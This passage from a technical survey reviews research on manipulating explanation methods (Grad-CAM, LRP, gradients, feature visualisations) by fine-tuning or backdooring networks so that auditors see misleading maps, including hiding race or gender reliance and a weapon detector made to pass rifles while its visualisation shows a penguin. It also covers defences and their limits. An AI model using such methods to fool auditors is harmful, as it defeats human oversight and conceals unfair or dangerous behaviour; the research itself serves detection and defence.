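The benefit did not reliably extend to attention maps, which many users of transformers read as explanations. The maps show how much weight the network gives to each patch, and a softmax makes the weights add up to 1. Larger learning rates can concentrate the weights on fewer patches, so a small change to the image can redirect more of the total. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax with a version that does not normalise the weights, the maps became steadier again. They also doubt that β-smoothing would help transformers much, because these networks usually already use a smooth function instead of the ReLU.

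These defences reduce the average damage but guarantee nothing about a particular image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead provides a certified map, which provably stays the same under any change to the image up to a certain total size. The guarantee covers only stability, so a certified map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

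## Fine-tuning experiments: passive and active fooling

The owner of a network can alter its weights once and change the explanation maps of every image submitted afterwards, whereas an attacker who alters images has to run a new search for each one. Heo and colleagues showed in 2019 that brief extra training is enough to do this, using VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, three convolutional networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The manipulated networks keep their original architecture, so inspecting it won't reveal anything like the extra feature maps that Viering and colleagues added to VGG-16.

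### Training with two goals

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to reduce a classification loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Heo and colleagues fine-tune the network, which means that they continue this training from the existing weights, and add a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_F(w, w_0)$$

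Here $w$ denotes the current weights and $w_0$ the original ones. The penalty $\mathcal{L}_F$ falls as the maps approach what the attacker wants, and λ scales the penalty relative to the classification loss. Heo and colleagues used values of λ between 0.25 and 15.

Suppose the two features of the model $2x_1 + x_2$ always have the same value in the data. The weights (2, 1) and (0, 3) then give every example the same score, as does any other pair that adds up to 3. An attacker who wants the gradient map (0, 3) can move the weights there through these pairs without changing the classification loss. The manifold theorem of Anders and colleagues shows that a network's gradients can similarly change while its outputs on real data stay the same. Fine-tuning finds such weights only approximately, so the model usually loses some accuracy.

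At each step, the attacker has to know how every weight affects the map. Grad-CAM already includes a backward pass, so Heo and colleagues treat this pass as part of the forward calculation and run a second backward pass through all of it. ReLUs are less of an obstacle here than in the attacks on images. In the two-feature model, the gradient map is the list of weights, so it changes with a small change to a weight but not to the input.

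Heo and colleagues attacked Grad-CAM and LRP. LRP was easier to manipulate when they stopped its backward pass early, at the last convolutional layer of VGG19 and the last block of layers in the other two networks. Stopping there gives a coarse map instead of one value per pixel.

### Passive fooling

Passive fooling makes the maps uninformative. Heo and colleagues define three penalties, which they average over the training images. For one image they are

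$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{location}} = \frac{1}{d}\lVert h(w) - m \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k} = \sum_{j \in P} |h_j(w)|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{centre}} = -\lVert C(h(w)) - C(h(w_0)) \rVert_1$$

where $h(w)$ is the map that the network produces with weights $w$, and $d$ is the number of values in it.

The location penalty pulls every map towards the same mask $m$, which is 1 in a frame along the image's edges and 0 in the middle. The frame is one seventh of the image wide on each side. The top-k penalty reduces the importance of $P$, the k% of pixels with the highest values in the original network's map. The centre-of-mass penalty, which Ghorbani and colleagues had used on single images, moves the map's centre $C$ away from its original position.

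A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019 asked what motivated passive attacks. Heo and colleagues answered that the maps mislead users even when they miss their target, because they hide the most important evidence. A location mask can also hide a chosen feature. To show this, they trained a network to predict income from tabular personal data, and its LRP map gave high importance to race and sex. They then fine-tuned the network with a mask that was zero for these two features. The new map hid the bias, while accuracy stayed at about 77%.

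About three quarters of the people in this dataset belong to the lower income group, so a model that always predicted a low income would be nearly as accurate as this one. The example shows that the owner can hide the two features, but it is a weak test of whether a useful model would keep its accuracy.

### Active fooling

Active fooling makes the maps point to something specific and wrong. Heo and colleagues try to swap the maps of two classes, African elephant ($c_1$) and fire engine ($c_2$):

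$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{active}} = \frac{1}{2d}\Big(\lVert h_{c_1}(w) - h_{c_2}(w_0)\rVert^2 + \lVert h_{c_2}(w) - h_{c_1}(w_0)\rVert^2\Big)$$

The first term pulls the new elephant map towards the old fire-engine map, and the second pulls the new fire-engine map towards the old elephant map. This requires images that contain both objects. Heo and colleagues made 1,300 composites, each a two-by-two grid of two elephant photographs and two fire-engine photographs. They varied the positions so that the network could not learn to highlight fixed corners. They fine-tuned on 1,100 composites and tested on the other 200. They still computed the classification loss on the ordinary ImageNet training photographs, and they consider this the key to preserving accuracy.

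A second NeurIPS reviewer doubted that results for one pair of classes in artificial grids would hold for any two objects in the same image, and suggested testing real photographs that contain both. Heo and colleagues show one such photograph, of a circus elephant pulling a fire engine. The manipulated VGG19 networks' explanations for "Indian elephant" highlight the fire engine. This result is encouraging for an attacker, especially because the fine-tuning used African elephants, but it comes from only one photograph.

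### The Fooling Success Rate

Heo and colleagues calculate a number for each test image and count the fooling as successful if that number falls within a fixed interval. The Fooling Success Rate (FSR) is the percentage of test images on which the fooling succeeds.

| Attack | Number calculated for each image | Interval for success |
|---|---|---|
| Location | mean squared difference between the map and the mask | 0 to 0.2 |
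| Top-k | remaining importance of the original top pixels | 0 to 0.3 |
| Centre of mass | distance the centre moved, divided by the image's diagonal | 0.1 to 1 |
| Active | difference between two rank correlations | 0.5 to 2 |

For the active attack on the elephant map, the number is

$$t = r\big(h_{c_1}(w),\, h_{c_2}(w_0)\big) - r\big(h_{c_1}(w),\, h_{c_1}(w_0)\big)$$

where $r$ is Spearman's rank correlation. If the new elephant map has a correlation of 0.60 with the old fire-engine map and 0.05 with the old elephant map, $t$ is 0.55, which counts as a success.

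Heo and colleagues set these thresholds by watching the maps and the numbers change during fine-tuning and picking the values at which the maps looked fooled to them. Someone else might have chosen different values, and a rate of 90% for one type of attack does not mean the same as 90% for another.

The location threshold excludes maps that are blank or flat. The frame covers 24/49 of the image, so a map with the same value everywhere differs from the mask by at least 0.25. But a map with 0.6 in the frame and 0.4 in the middle differs by only 0.16 and passes, although a viewer might see little contrast.

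The active threshold can be too strict. After a perfect swap, the first correlation is 1 and the second is the correlation between the two old maps. If that correlation is 0.6, a perfect swap scores only 0.4 and counts as a failure.

The reviewer who questioned the composites also wanted a more direct measure, such as the rank correlation between the maps before and after the attack. Rank correlation would measure how much the map had changed, but not whether the importance had moved to the frame. Reporting the underlying numbers alongside the success rates would have settled most of these doubts.

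### How often the attacks worked

Heo and colleagues tested the passive attacks on 10,000 randomly chosen images from the ImageNet validation set, which they had not used for fine-tuning. The table gives success rates in percent. For the active attack, the first figure is for the elephant map and the second for the fire-engine map.

| Attack and network | Attack on coarse LRP: LRP fooled | Attack on coarse LRP: Grad-CAM fooled | Attack on Grad-CAM: Grad-CAM fooled | Attack on Grad-CAM: coarse LRP fooled |
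|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, VGG19 | 87.5 | 0.8 | 89.2 | 5.8 |
| Location, ResNet50 | 83.2 | 42.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
| Location, DenseNet121 | 26.6 | 35.7 | 81.8 | 0.4 |
| Top-k, VGG19 | 96.3 | 31.5 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| Top-k, ResNet50 | 61.5 | 46.3 | 99.9 | 5.3 |
| Top-k, DenseNet121 | 53.8 | 62.3 | 98.3 | 1.9 |
| Centre of mass, VGG19 | 99.9 | 49.9 | 81.0 | 66.3 |
| Centre of mass, ResNet50 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 0.8 |
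| Centre of mass, DenseNet121 | 51.9 | 66.8 | 72.7 | 21.8 |
| Active, VGG19 | 94.5 / 95.0 | 96.5 / 96.5 | 1.0 / 70.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Active, ResNet50 | 34.0 / 31.5 | 90.5 / 75.0 | 76.0 / 87.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Active, DenseNet121 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

When the attacker tests the same method that the penalty targeted, 17 of the 18 passive attacks succeed on more than half of the images. The exception is the location attack on LRP in DenseNet121.

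The active attack is much less reliable. On VGG19 with LRP, it swaps both maps in about 95% of composites, and the full pixel-level LRP maps are also swapped in 96 to 97%. The elephant map then has negative values on the elephant and positive ones on the fire engine. With Grad-CAM on the same network, the fire-engine map comes to resemble the old elephant map in 70% of composites, but the elephant map comes to resemble the old fire-engine map in only 1%.

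The active attack almost never meets the success threshold on DenseNet121, even though Heo and colleagues raised λ to 15, compared with 2 for the other networks. They suspect that the threshold is partly responsible, because some of the DenseNet121 maps look altered. Maps that are not fully swapped tend to spread over both objects, so they are less informative but don't point to the wrong object.

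### The cost in accuracy

Heo and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at about 2 percentage points for top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct) and about 1 point for top-5 accuracy (the share for which the correct class is among the five highest scores). The top-1 figure is a fair average, since the mean loss over all 24 manipulated networks is 1.6 points, but the losses vary a lot. The location attack on LRP in ResNet50 lowered top-1 accuracy from 76.1% to 73.0%, a loss of 3.1 points, or about 1,550 of the 50,000 validation images. At the other end of the range, the active attack on Grad-CAM in the same network lowered it by only 0.2 points.

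| Network | Original top-1 accuracy | Range after manipulation | Original top-5 accuracy | Range after manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 70.4–72.1% | 90.9% | 89.8–90.7% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 73.0–75.9% | 92.9% | 91.3–92.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 71.7–73.7% | 92.0% | 90.4–91.6% |

A regulator rarely has the original network for comparison, but a client who ordered a standard ResNet50 and knows its published accuracy might notice a 3-point drop.

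Heo and colleagues also checked whether the active attack had reduced accuracy on the two swapped classes in particular, and concluded that it had not. On VGG19 with LRP, though, accuracy on fire engines fell from 94% to 78%. With only 50 validation images per class, that is eight more errors, and one such drop among a dozen comparisons may be chance. But it occurred in the network where the swap worked best, so the test would be worth repeating with more images.

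### Uneven transfer between LRP and Grad-CAM

An attacker may not know which explanation method an auditor will use, so it matters whether fooling one method also fools another. Attacks on LRP often carried over to Grad-CAM. In four of the nine passive cases, and in the active attack on ResNet50, they fooled Grad-CAM more often than they fooled LRP. Attacks on Grad-CAM rarely carried over to LRP, except for the top-k and centre-of-mass attacks on VGG19 and, to a lesser extent, the centre-of-mass attack on DenseNet121.

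Heo and colleagues attribute the transfer to the methods' shared use of gradients but do not explain the asymmetry. In VGG19, it may arise because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a whole feature map, including cells where the filter did not respond. For example, a feature map with two cells might have activations (4, 0) and gradients (1, 1). The average gradient is 1, so the map adds (4, 0) to Grad-CAM. If the attacker changes the second gradient to −3, the average becomes −1 and the contribution becomes (−4, 0). Gradient times activation, which is close to what LRP calculates in the layers above, is (4, 0) in both cases. The attacker can therefore reverse the Grad-CAM map by changing gradients that LRP multiplies by zero.

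This can't be the whole explanation, because the asymmetry in the passive attacks is largest in ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Both networks average each feature map over the grid just before the final layer, so all cells in a map have the same gradient there.

Some apparent transfer may not come from the attack. After the location attack on Grad-CAM, gradient maps at the same coarse layer passed the threshold for 92.1% of images in DenseNet121 and for none in the other two networks. Heo and colleagues give no success rates for the original networks, so DenseNet121's gradient maps might already have passed before the attack.

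### Does the network still rely on the old regions?

Heo and colleagues use a pixel-removal test to check whether fine-tuning changed how the network makes its decisions, in which case the new map could be correct. They destroy an image piece by piece, starting with the regions that a map ranks highest, and record how far the network's score falls. The score should fall quickly if the map correctly identifies the regions that matter. A larger area over the resulting curve means a better map.

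They ran the test on 10,000 images with DenseNet121, before and after the top-k attack on Grad-CAM. Removing regions in the order of the original map lowered the scores of the original and manipulated networks almost identically. Removing them in the order of the manipulated map lowered both networks' scores more slowly than removing them at random. They conclude that the manipulated network still relies on much the same regions as before and that its new map is wrong.

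This is the strongest of their answers, because the test measures the network's response directly rather than through another gradient. The important result is that the original map still works for the manipulated network. The manipulated map does worse than random, but this matters less because the top-k penalty explicitly moves importance away from the regions that mattered.

However, the test covers only one of the 24 manipulated networks, and it compares which regions of an image the networks rely on, not how they use them. A network that recognises an elephant by its outline and one that recognises it by the texture of its skin might both lose score when the same regions are destroyed. Destroying parts of a photograph also creates images unlike those in the training data, so the result depends somewhat on how the two networks handle damaged images.

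### Noise, adversarial training and smoothing

Heo and colleagues argue that detecting or undoing the manipulation would not be simple. Researchers can detect some adversarial examples by adding a little random noise to the image, so they tried adding noise to the weights of a ResNet50 whose LRP maps had been manipulated by location fooling. As the noise increased, the accuracy of the original and manipulated networks fell in much the same way, and the fooling success rates did not change radically.

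The evidence is too limited for that conclusion. The experiment rules out only weight noise, a crude method, on one network. It does not test a more obvious remedy that another of the NeurIPS reviewers had asked about, fine-tuning the manipulated network again with the ordinary classification loss. This might restore the old maps if the fooled ones persist only because of the penalty.

Heo and colleagues also manipulated an adversarially trained ResNet50. They continued the adversarial training during the attack, and the network kept its accuracy on both ordinary and adversarially altered images while its Grad-CAM maps moved to the frame. They show example maps for this experiment but give no success rate. Grad-CAM was probably an easier target than the pixel gradient would have been. As Lunk and colleagues explain, adversarial training shapes the gradient with respect to the pixels, whereas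 Grad-CAM uses gradients at an internal layer.

SmoothGrad was the hardest method to fool. Heo and colleagues ran the location attack on VGG19 with the gradient explanation and looked at how the SmoothGrad maps changed. By the time these maps looked convincingly fooled, the network's top-5 accuracy had dropped by about 10 percentage points, compared with at most 1.6 in the other attacks. One NeurIPS reviewer called this result very important because it shows a real difference between explanation methods. Heo and colleagues suggest that methods that combine gradients from many points are harder to fool than those that use a single point.

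That is plausible, but the penalty targeted the plain gradient, so an attacker who put SmoothGrad itself into the penalty might lose less accuracy. It is also unclear how much accuracy the model would have lost if the attack had only needed to fool the plain gradient. In the main experiments, Heo and colleagues did not attack the gradient at the coarse layer because its maps were too noisy. Part of the 10 points may therefore come from the difficulty of attacking a noisy gradient and not from the averaging.

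### Why Grad-CAM passes the weight-randomisation check

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the random-weights check, which guided backpropagation fails. If a map hardly changes when random numbers replace the trained weights, it cannot be explaining what the network learned.

They randomise the weights in two ways. The cascading version starts at the output and randomises one layer after another until no trained weights remain. The other version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others. In a related test, they train a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

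Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially and passed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by the Grad-CAM map, failed, as did guided backpropagation. Results for gradient times input and IG depended on the measure. Their maps kept the visible shape of the object, but the signs of the values were scrambled. Rank correlation stayed high for the absolute values but dropped to about zero for the signed ones.

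Grad-CAM can pass this check and still be easy to fool because the check and fine-tuning change the network differently. Random weights destroy the network's ability to classify, so its map should change, whereas fine-tuning keeps the predictions nearly the same, so its map should stay the same. In the model with two equal features, changing the weights from (2, 1) to (−0.3, 0.8) alters both the scores and the gradient map, so the gradient passes the check. Changing them to (0, 3) alters the map but not the scores.

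The attacker exploits the explanation's sensitivity to the weights. A manipulated network would probably also pass the weight-randomization check, since random weights would destroy its false map just as they destroy the map of an unmanipulated network. Heo and colleagues therefore propose resistance to model manipulation as an additional requirement.

The check is also a poor way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that a map of random noise scores extremely well. Two unrelated noise maps have almost no structural similarity, so noise appears highly sensitive to the weights. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on the check but clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG in tests that covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the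 prediction.

A map can also stay similar for good reasons when weights are randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of ResNet-34, the scores before and after remained correlated, because this type of network has connections that carry signals around a layer. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its structure. And if the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, randomising the weights above them cannot make the grass affect the output.

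The outcome of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and reports that both the ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation passed this modified test. Failing the original check is therefore a reason to suspect that a method ignores the network, but it doesn't prove it.

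### Later fine-tuning attacks

The closest follow-up to the original experiments is an attack by Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*. Their loss has the same two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\,\mathrm{dsim}\big(h(x; w),\, r_x\big)$$

where dsim measures how much the map differs from a target $r_x$ that can vary from image to image. Images with a small visual trigger get a false target, while ordinary images keep the original network's map as their target. The sticker of Viering and colleagues worked in the same way, whereas the attack of Heo and colleagues distorts the maps of ordinary images.

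The trigger can change only the map, change the prediction while the map points to something irrelevant, or change the prediction and leave the original map in place. The last option hides the attack completely. Noppel and colleagues report success with gradient explanations, Grad-CAM-style maps and propagation-based maps. They replace ReLUs with softplus during fine-tuning and restore them afterwards. Their results support the general technique on other tasks, but they did not repeat the elephant swap or check its success rates.

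At least some of these backdoors are reversible. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) shows CIFAR-10 images whose Grad-CAM maps turn into squares when the trigger appears. In these examples, its defence restores the original maps and predictions. An attack that changes every map without a trigger may need a different defence.

Fine-tuning can also manipulate feature visualisation, which explains part of a network instead of a single prediction. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts it to maximise a chosen neuron's response, so the resulting image should show what the neuron detects. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) fine-tune the network so that this search ends at an image of their choice. They change the neuron's response mainly along the path from noise to the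 target image, where real photographs do not normally lie, and use a second loss term to preserve its response to real images.

One attack on ResNet-50 made the visualisation of a "wolf spider" neuron resemble a Dalmatian with a tennis ball and lowered the model's accuracy from 76.13% to 75.13%. Another targeted a weapon detector built with CLIP and designed to classify assault rifles as harmless. An auditor could have discovered this by visualising the detector's rifle feature, but after the attack the visualisation showed a penguin. The detector still recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before the attack.

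Bareeva and colleagues also varied the size of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The smallest version lost 51 points of accuracy during the attack and the largest only 2, and the manipulated pictures generally came closer to the target in larger networks. Network size may help explain why the elephant swap failed on DenseNet121. VGG19 has about 144 million weights, ResNet50 about 26 million and DenseNet121 about 8 million, and the swap's success with LRP followed the same order. But the three networks differ in many other ways, and the passive attacks on Grad-CAM worked well on DenseNet121.

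They suggest detecting the attack by looking at the real images that a neuron responds to most strongly. The wolf-spider neuron still responded mostly to spiders, although the picture meant to explain it showed a Dalmatian. Like the pixel-removal test, this check compares the explanation with the network's behaviour on actual inputs.

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) extends fine-tuning attacks to explanations of which internal channels work together. AlexNet, an older image classifier, kept its accuracy of 56.5%. The experiments also include ResNet-50.

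### Vision transformers

The original penalties do not carry over directly to vision transformers, partly because these networks have no single standard Grad-CAM. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that some versions use the network's representations of image patches in place of feature maps, while others apply gradients to the attention weights between patches. The user also has to choose a layer and, for attention, a way to combine several sets of weights. An attacker could fool one version without affecting another.

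LRP has a similar problem. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), the standard rules often fail on vision transformers, and a newer variant adds a rule for dividing relevance between the attention weights and the values they multiply.

Some of these maps are also poor before any attack. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) ran a pixel-removal test on a small vision transformer, in which lower scores are better. Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as random removal at 0.480. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored 0.221. Fooling Grad-CAM on this network would achieve little, because its unmanipulated map already fails to identify the pixels that matter.

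Most direct evidence about transformers comes from attacks on inputs. Babadi and Karimipour attacked CLIP through its inputs, and avoided Grad-CAM and IG because these often give unstable maps on such networks. Bareeva and colleagues did fine-tune transformers, including ViT-L/32, but to manipulate feature visualisations. For ViT-L/32, the manipulated picture matched the target mainly in composition, with shapes resembling sea lions on rocks against a blue background.

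A non-adversarial study suggests that attention maps may be easy to steer by fine-tuning. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained a vision transformer's attention to resemble human attention and preserved the model's performance. The equivalent procedure failed on ResNet-50, where the correlation with human attention fell from 0.39 to 0.11 and top-1 accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Heo and colleagues had moved a ResNet-50's maps to the image frame while losing 2 to 3 points of accuracy, but a fixed frame is a much simpler target than a different human attention map for every photograph.

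## Fine-tuning experiments: matching a chosen map and hiding a sensitive feature

Heo and colleagues tried to preserve the network's accuracy when they moved explanation maps to the edge of the image, but individual predictions could still change. Anders and colleagues set a stricter goal in their image experiments. They wanted the manipulated network to give the same outputs as the original and its maps to match a complete picture. Dimanov and colleagues worked with tabular data and wanted only to make one sensitive feature stop looking important.

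### Pulling every map towards "42"

Anders and colleagues could write down the weights of their dishonest bank's model by hand, but nobody can do this for a network that classifies images. They instead copy the original network $g$ and fine-tune the copy $\tilde{g}$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lVert g(x_i) - \tilde{g}(x_i) \rVert^2 + \gamma \sum_i \lVert h_{\tilde{g}}(x_i) - h^t \rVert^2$$

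over the training images $x_i$. The first sum penalises any difference between the outputs of the two networks, and the second penalises any difference between the copy's maps and the target map $h^t$. The formula contains no labels, because the copy learns to imitate the original network, including its mistakes. An attacker therefore needs only a trained network and a supply of typical images.

The weighting $\gamma$ was 4 in the main experiments, a value that is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the maps and outputs.

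The target for every image was the same picture of the number 42. A user who looked at several maps would notice this at once, as they would with the smiley face used by Viering and colleagues. Anders and colleagues point out that an attacker could use different targets for different groups of images.

They ran the attack on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network for the other two. They attacked the gradient, gradient times input, IG and LRP. On test images not used in fine-tuning, the structural similarity between the manipulated maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Their theorem did not settle whether a viewer would recognise the attacker's drawing, but the 42 is easy to read in their example maps.

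The table gives each network's accuracy in percent.

| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97 | 94.72 | 92.47 |
| Gradient manipulated | 98.84 | 94.58 | 91.77 |
| Gradient times input manipulated | 98.96 | 94.48 | 91.53 |
| IG manipulated | 98.95 | 94.65 | 91.62 |
| LRP manipulated | 98.95 | 94.68 | 92.08 |

Anders and colleagues summarise the change in accuracy as about 0.2 percent. That is fair for the two easier datasets, where the largest loss is 0.24 points. On CIFAR-10 the loss is between 0.39 and 0.94 points, or up to 94 extra errors on the 10,000 test images. The loss is still small, and a regulator without the original network could not notice it.

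The outputs follow the same pattern. The mean squared difference between the two networks' class probabilities is about 0.001 on MNIST and at most 0.00015 on FashionMNIST, but between 0.006 and 0.009 on CIFAR-10. The theorem guarantees that a network with exactly the same outputs on real data exists, but fine-tuning gets less close to this on colour photographs than on digits.

The results for IG go beyond the theorem, which does not cover IG for general networks. Completeness fixes the sum of an IG map's values, but an attacker can still draw a 42 because Anders and colleagues take absolute values and rescale each map to add up to 1 before comparing it with the target. Positive and negative values can therefore cancel in the original sum and still form the 42 in the picture. In their example images, a single manipulated network produces the 42 with the gradient, gradient times input and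 IG.

### Projecting the map onto the data

The theorem also suggests a repair. Since two networks with the same outputs on the data manifold can differ only in how they respond to steps away from it, Anders and colleagues remove the off-manifold part of the map and keep the rest. If the vectors $q_1, \dots, q_d$ have length 1, are perpendicular to each other and point along the manifold at the image $x$, the repaired map is

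$$\hat{h}(x) = P\,h(x), \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{d} q_k\, q_k^{T}$$

In the credit example, this gives about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for gender, income and taxes with both the original and the manipulated weights, so gender again has 88% of the total.

The bank's tax rule directly gives the direction to remove, but for images the directions along the manifold have to be estimated from data. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues find an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fit a flat 30-dimensional surface to them. They chose 30 dimensions by checking how well they could reconstruct the images from those directions alone.

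This fails on CIFAR-10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours are other photographs with similar pixel values, not slight variations of it. Anders and colleagues instead train an autoencoder for each class. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. A small change to the code should turn one realistic image into another, so the decoder's derivatives show which pixel changes lead along the manifold. They keep the directions in which the rebuilt image changes most. They prove that this works for an autoencoder that rebuilds every image perfectly, but acknowledge that they have no proof for a real one.

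The calculation for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four GPUs, whereas an ordinary gradient map needs one backward pass. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Anders and colleagues describe the same task for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging, and leave it to future work.

The projection needs small adjustments for the other methods. For gradient times input, they project the gradient first and then multiply by the image. For IG, each gradient along the line from the baseline to the image should have its own projection, but most points on that line are not realistic images. They therefore use the image's own projection throughout, which they report works better in practice.

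After the projection, the 42 largely disappears, and the maps of the original and manipulated networks look alike. The repaired maps are also less noisy than ordinary ones. Anders and colleagues expected this, since training does not determine the off-manifold part of the gradient and leaves it more or less random. They also ran a pixel-removal test on FashionMNIST, filling in each removed pixel from its surroundings to keep the images closer to realistic ones. The repaired maps performed well, so the projection doesn't seem to discard the pixels the network relies on.

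This success is evidence that the 42 lay mostly in off-manifold directions. The projection removes only those directions, and the 42 disappears with them. If fine-tuning had produced the 42 by changing how the network responds to realistic changes in an image, the projection would have left it in place.

Two repaired maps might also look alike partly because both look like digits. On MNIST, the projection discards 754 of 784 directions, and what remains has to look like a combination of digit strokes, whatever the network does. A good control would be to project the maps onto 30 random directions. This would shrink the drawing and the rest of the map by about the same proportion, so the two networks' maps should stay as different as before. If they did, discarding directions could not by itself explain why the maps agree after the real projection.

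### An attacker who expects the projection

An attacker who knows that the auditor will project the maps can put the projected map into the loss. Anders and colleagues tried this with the same settings as before, and the projected maps resembled the 42 much less than unprojected maps do after an ordinary attack. Raising $\gamma$ from 4 to 9 gave a similar result.

However, projection partly guarantees a low similarity to the 42, because a projected map can contain only the part of the drawing that lies along the manifold. For a drawing unrelated to the data, that would be about a fifth of its length on MNIST or FashionMNIST, even if the attacker had complete control over the network. A more informative experiment would test whether the attacker can change the projected map at all, or can move it towards a target that the map can contain, such as the strokes of a different digit.

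The guarantee behind the projection also requires the two networks to agree exactly on the manifold, because even a tiny difference between their outputs can have a steep slope. The sawtooth that Viering and colleagues added to their class scores never exceeds 0.01 but has a slope of 100. An attacker could build a similar sawtooth along the manifold, where it would dominate the projected map and hardly affect the outputs. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a function, so the experiments show that the projection resists an informed attacker who fine-tunes. They do not show that it resists one who edits the network by hand.

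### Lowering the importance of one feature

Dimanov and colleagues start from a trained network and continue its training with a different penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}} \right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $n$ is the number of people in the training data, and $x_{ij}$ is the value of the sensitive feature $j$, such as gender, for person $i$. The penalty is large if small changes in that feature change the loss, so training makes the network less sensitive to them. The experiments use $\alpha = 3$ and 100 training steps. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 10 work reasonably well. With a much larger $\alpha$, the network ignores every feature and gives everyone the same answer.

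Heo and colleagues had penalised the gradient of one class score. Dimanov and colleagues use the gradient of the loss because it also depends on the other classes, and they expect it to transfer better to other explanation methods and to new people. For two classes, the relation between the two gradients is simple. If $s$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class, and $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class, then

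$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j} = -(1 - p)\, \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_j}$$

A slope of 2 in the score difference therefore adds 1 to the penalty sum for a person with $p = 0.5$, but only 0.02 for a person with $p = 0.99$. The penalty mainly affects people whom the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence.

They tested the attack on four datasets: Adult (census records for predicting income), German (credit risk), Bank (a bank's marketing data) and COMPAS (data on criminal defendants). The networks had between zero and nine hidden layers. The table shows the results for gender in the Adult training data, averaged over ten networks with five hidden layers. Rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least.

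| Method | Average rank of gender before | After | People with gender in the top five before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| IG | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0 |
| SHAP | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 28.6 |

LIME makes random changes to a person's data, records the network's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them, without using gradients. The attack also lowers gender's rank in LIME's explanations, although slightly less. The SHAP results come from Expected Gradients, which approximates Shapley values by averaging IG over many baselines, so they are closer to the IG results than one might expect from the name.

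Gender was seldom the main reason for a prediction even before the attack. It ranked first for about 106 people according to SHAP, for 63 according to gradient times input, and for fewer according to the other methods. The experiment shows that an owner can hide a feature of moderate importance, but it does not test a network like the dishonest bank's, in which gender alone determines the decision.

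### How many decisions changed

This attack changes the network's decisions much more than that of Anders and colleagues. The next table gives the results on test data, averaged over networks of all ten depths. Each range covers the sensitive features that Dimanov and colleagues tried on that dataset.

| Dataset | Loss of accuracy | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.7–3.1 points | 10.3–10.7% |
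| Bank | 2.2–2.3 points | 7.4–7.5% |
| COMPAS | 2.7–3.2 points | 18.4–19.0% |
| German | 4.2–5.8 points | 15.9–17.7% |

On the COMPAS training data, the share of changed predictions reaches almost 20%.

Most of these changes don't show up in the loss of accuracy because they partly cancel out. With two classes, every changed prediction goes either from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct. For gender on Adult, accuracy fell by 2.7 points and 10.3% of predictions changed, so about 6.5% of people went from a correct prediction to a wrong one and 3.8% went the other way.

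After the attack, the model's decision changed for about 7% to 19% of people, depending on the dataset. Dimanov and colleagues describe the change to the model as small, but it is not small by the usual conditions for fooling, because an explanation should change when the decision does. Part of the change may be ordinary instability, since two networks trained on the same data from different starting points also disagree about some people. Comparing these percentages with how often two such networks disagree would show how much of the change the attack caused.

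### A true explanation of an unfair model

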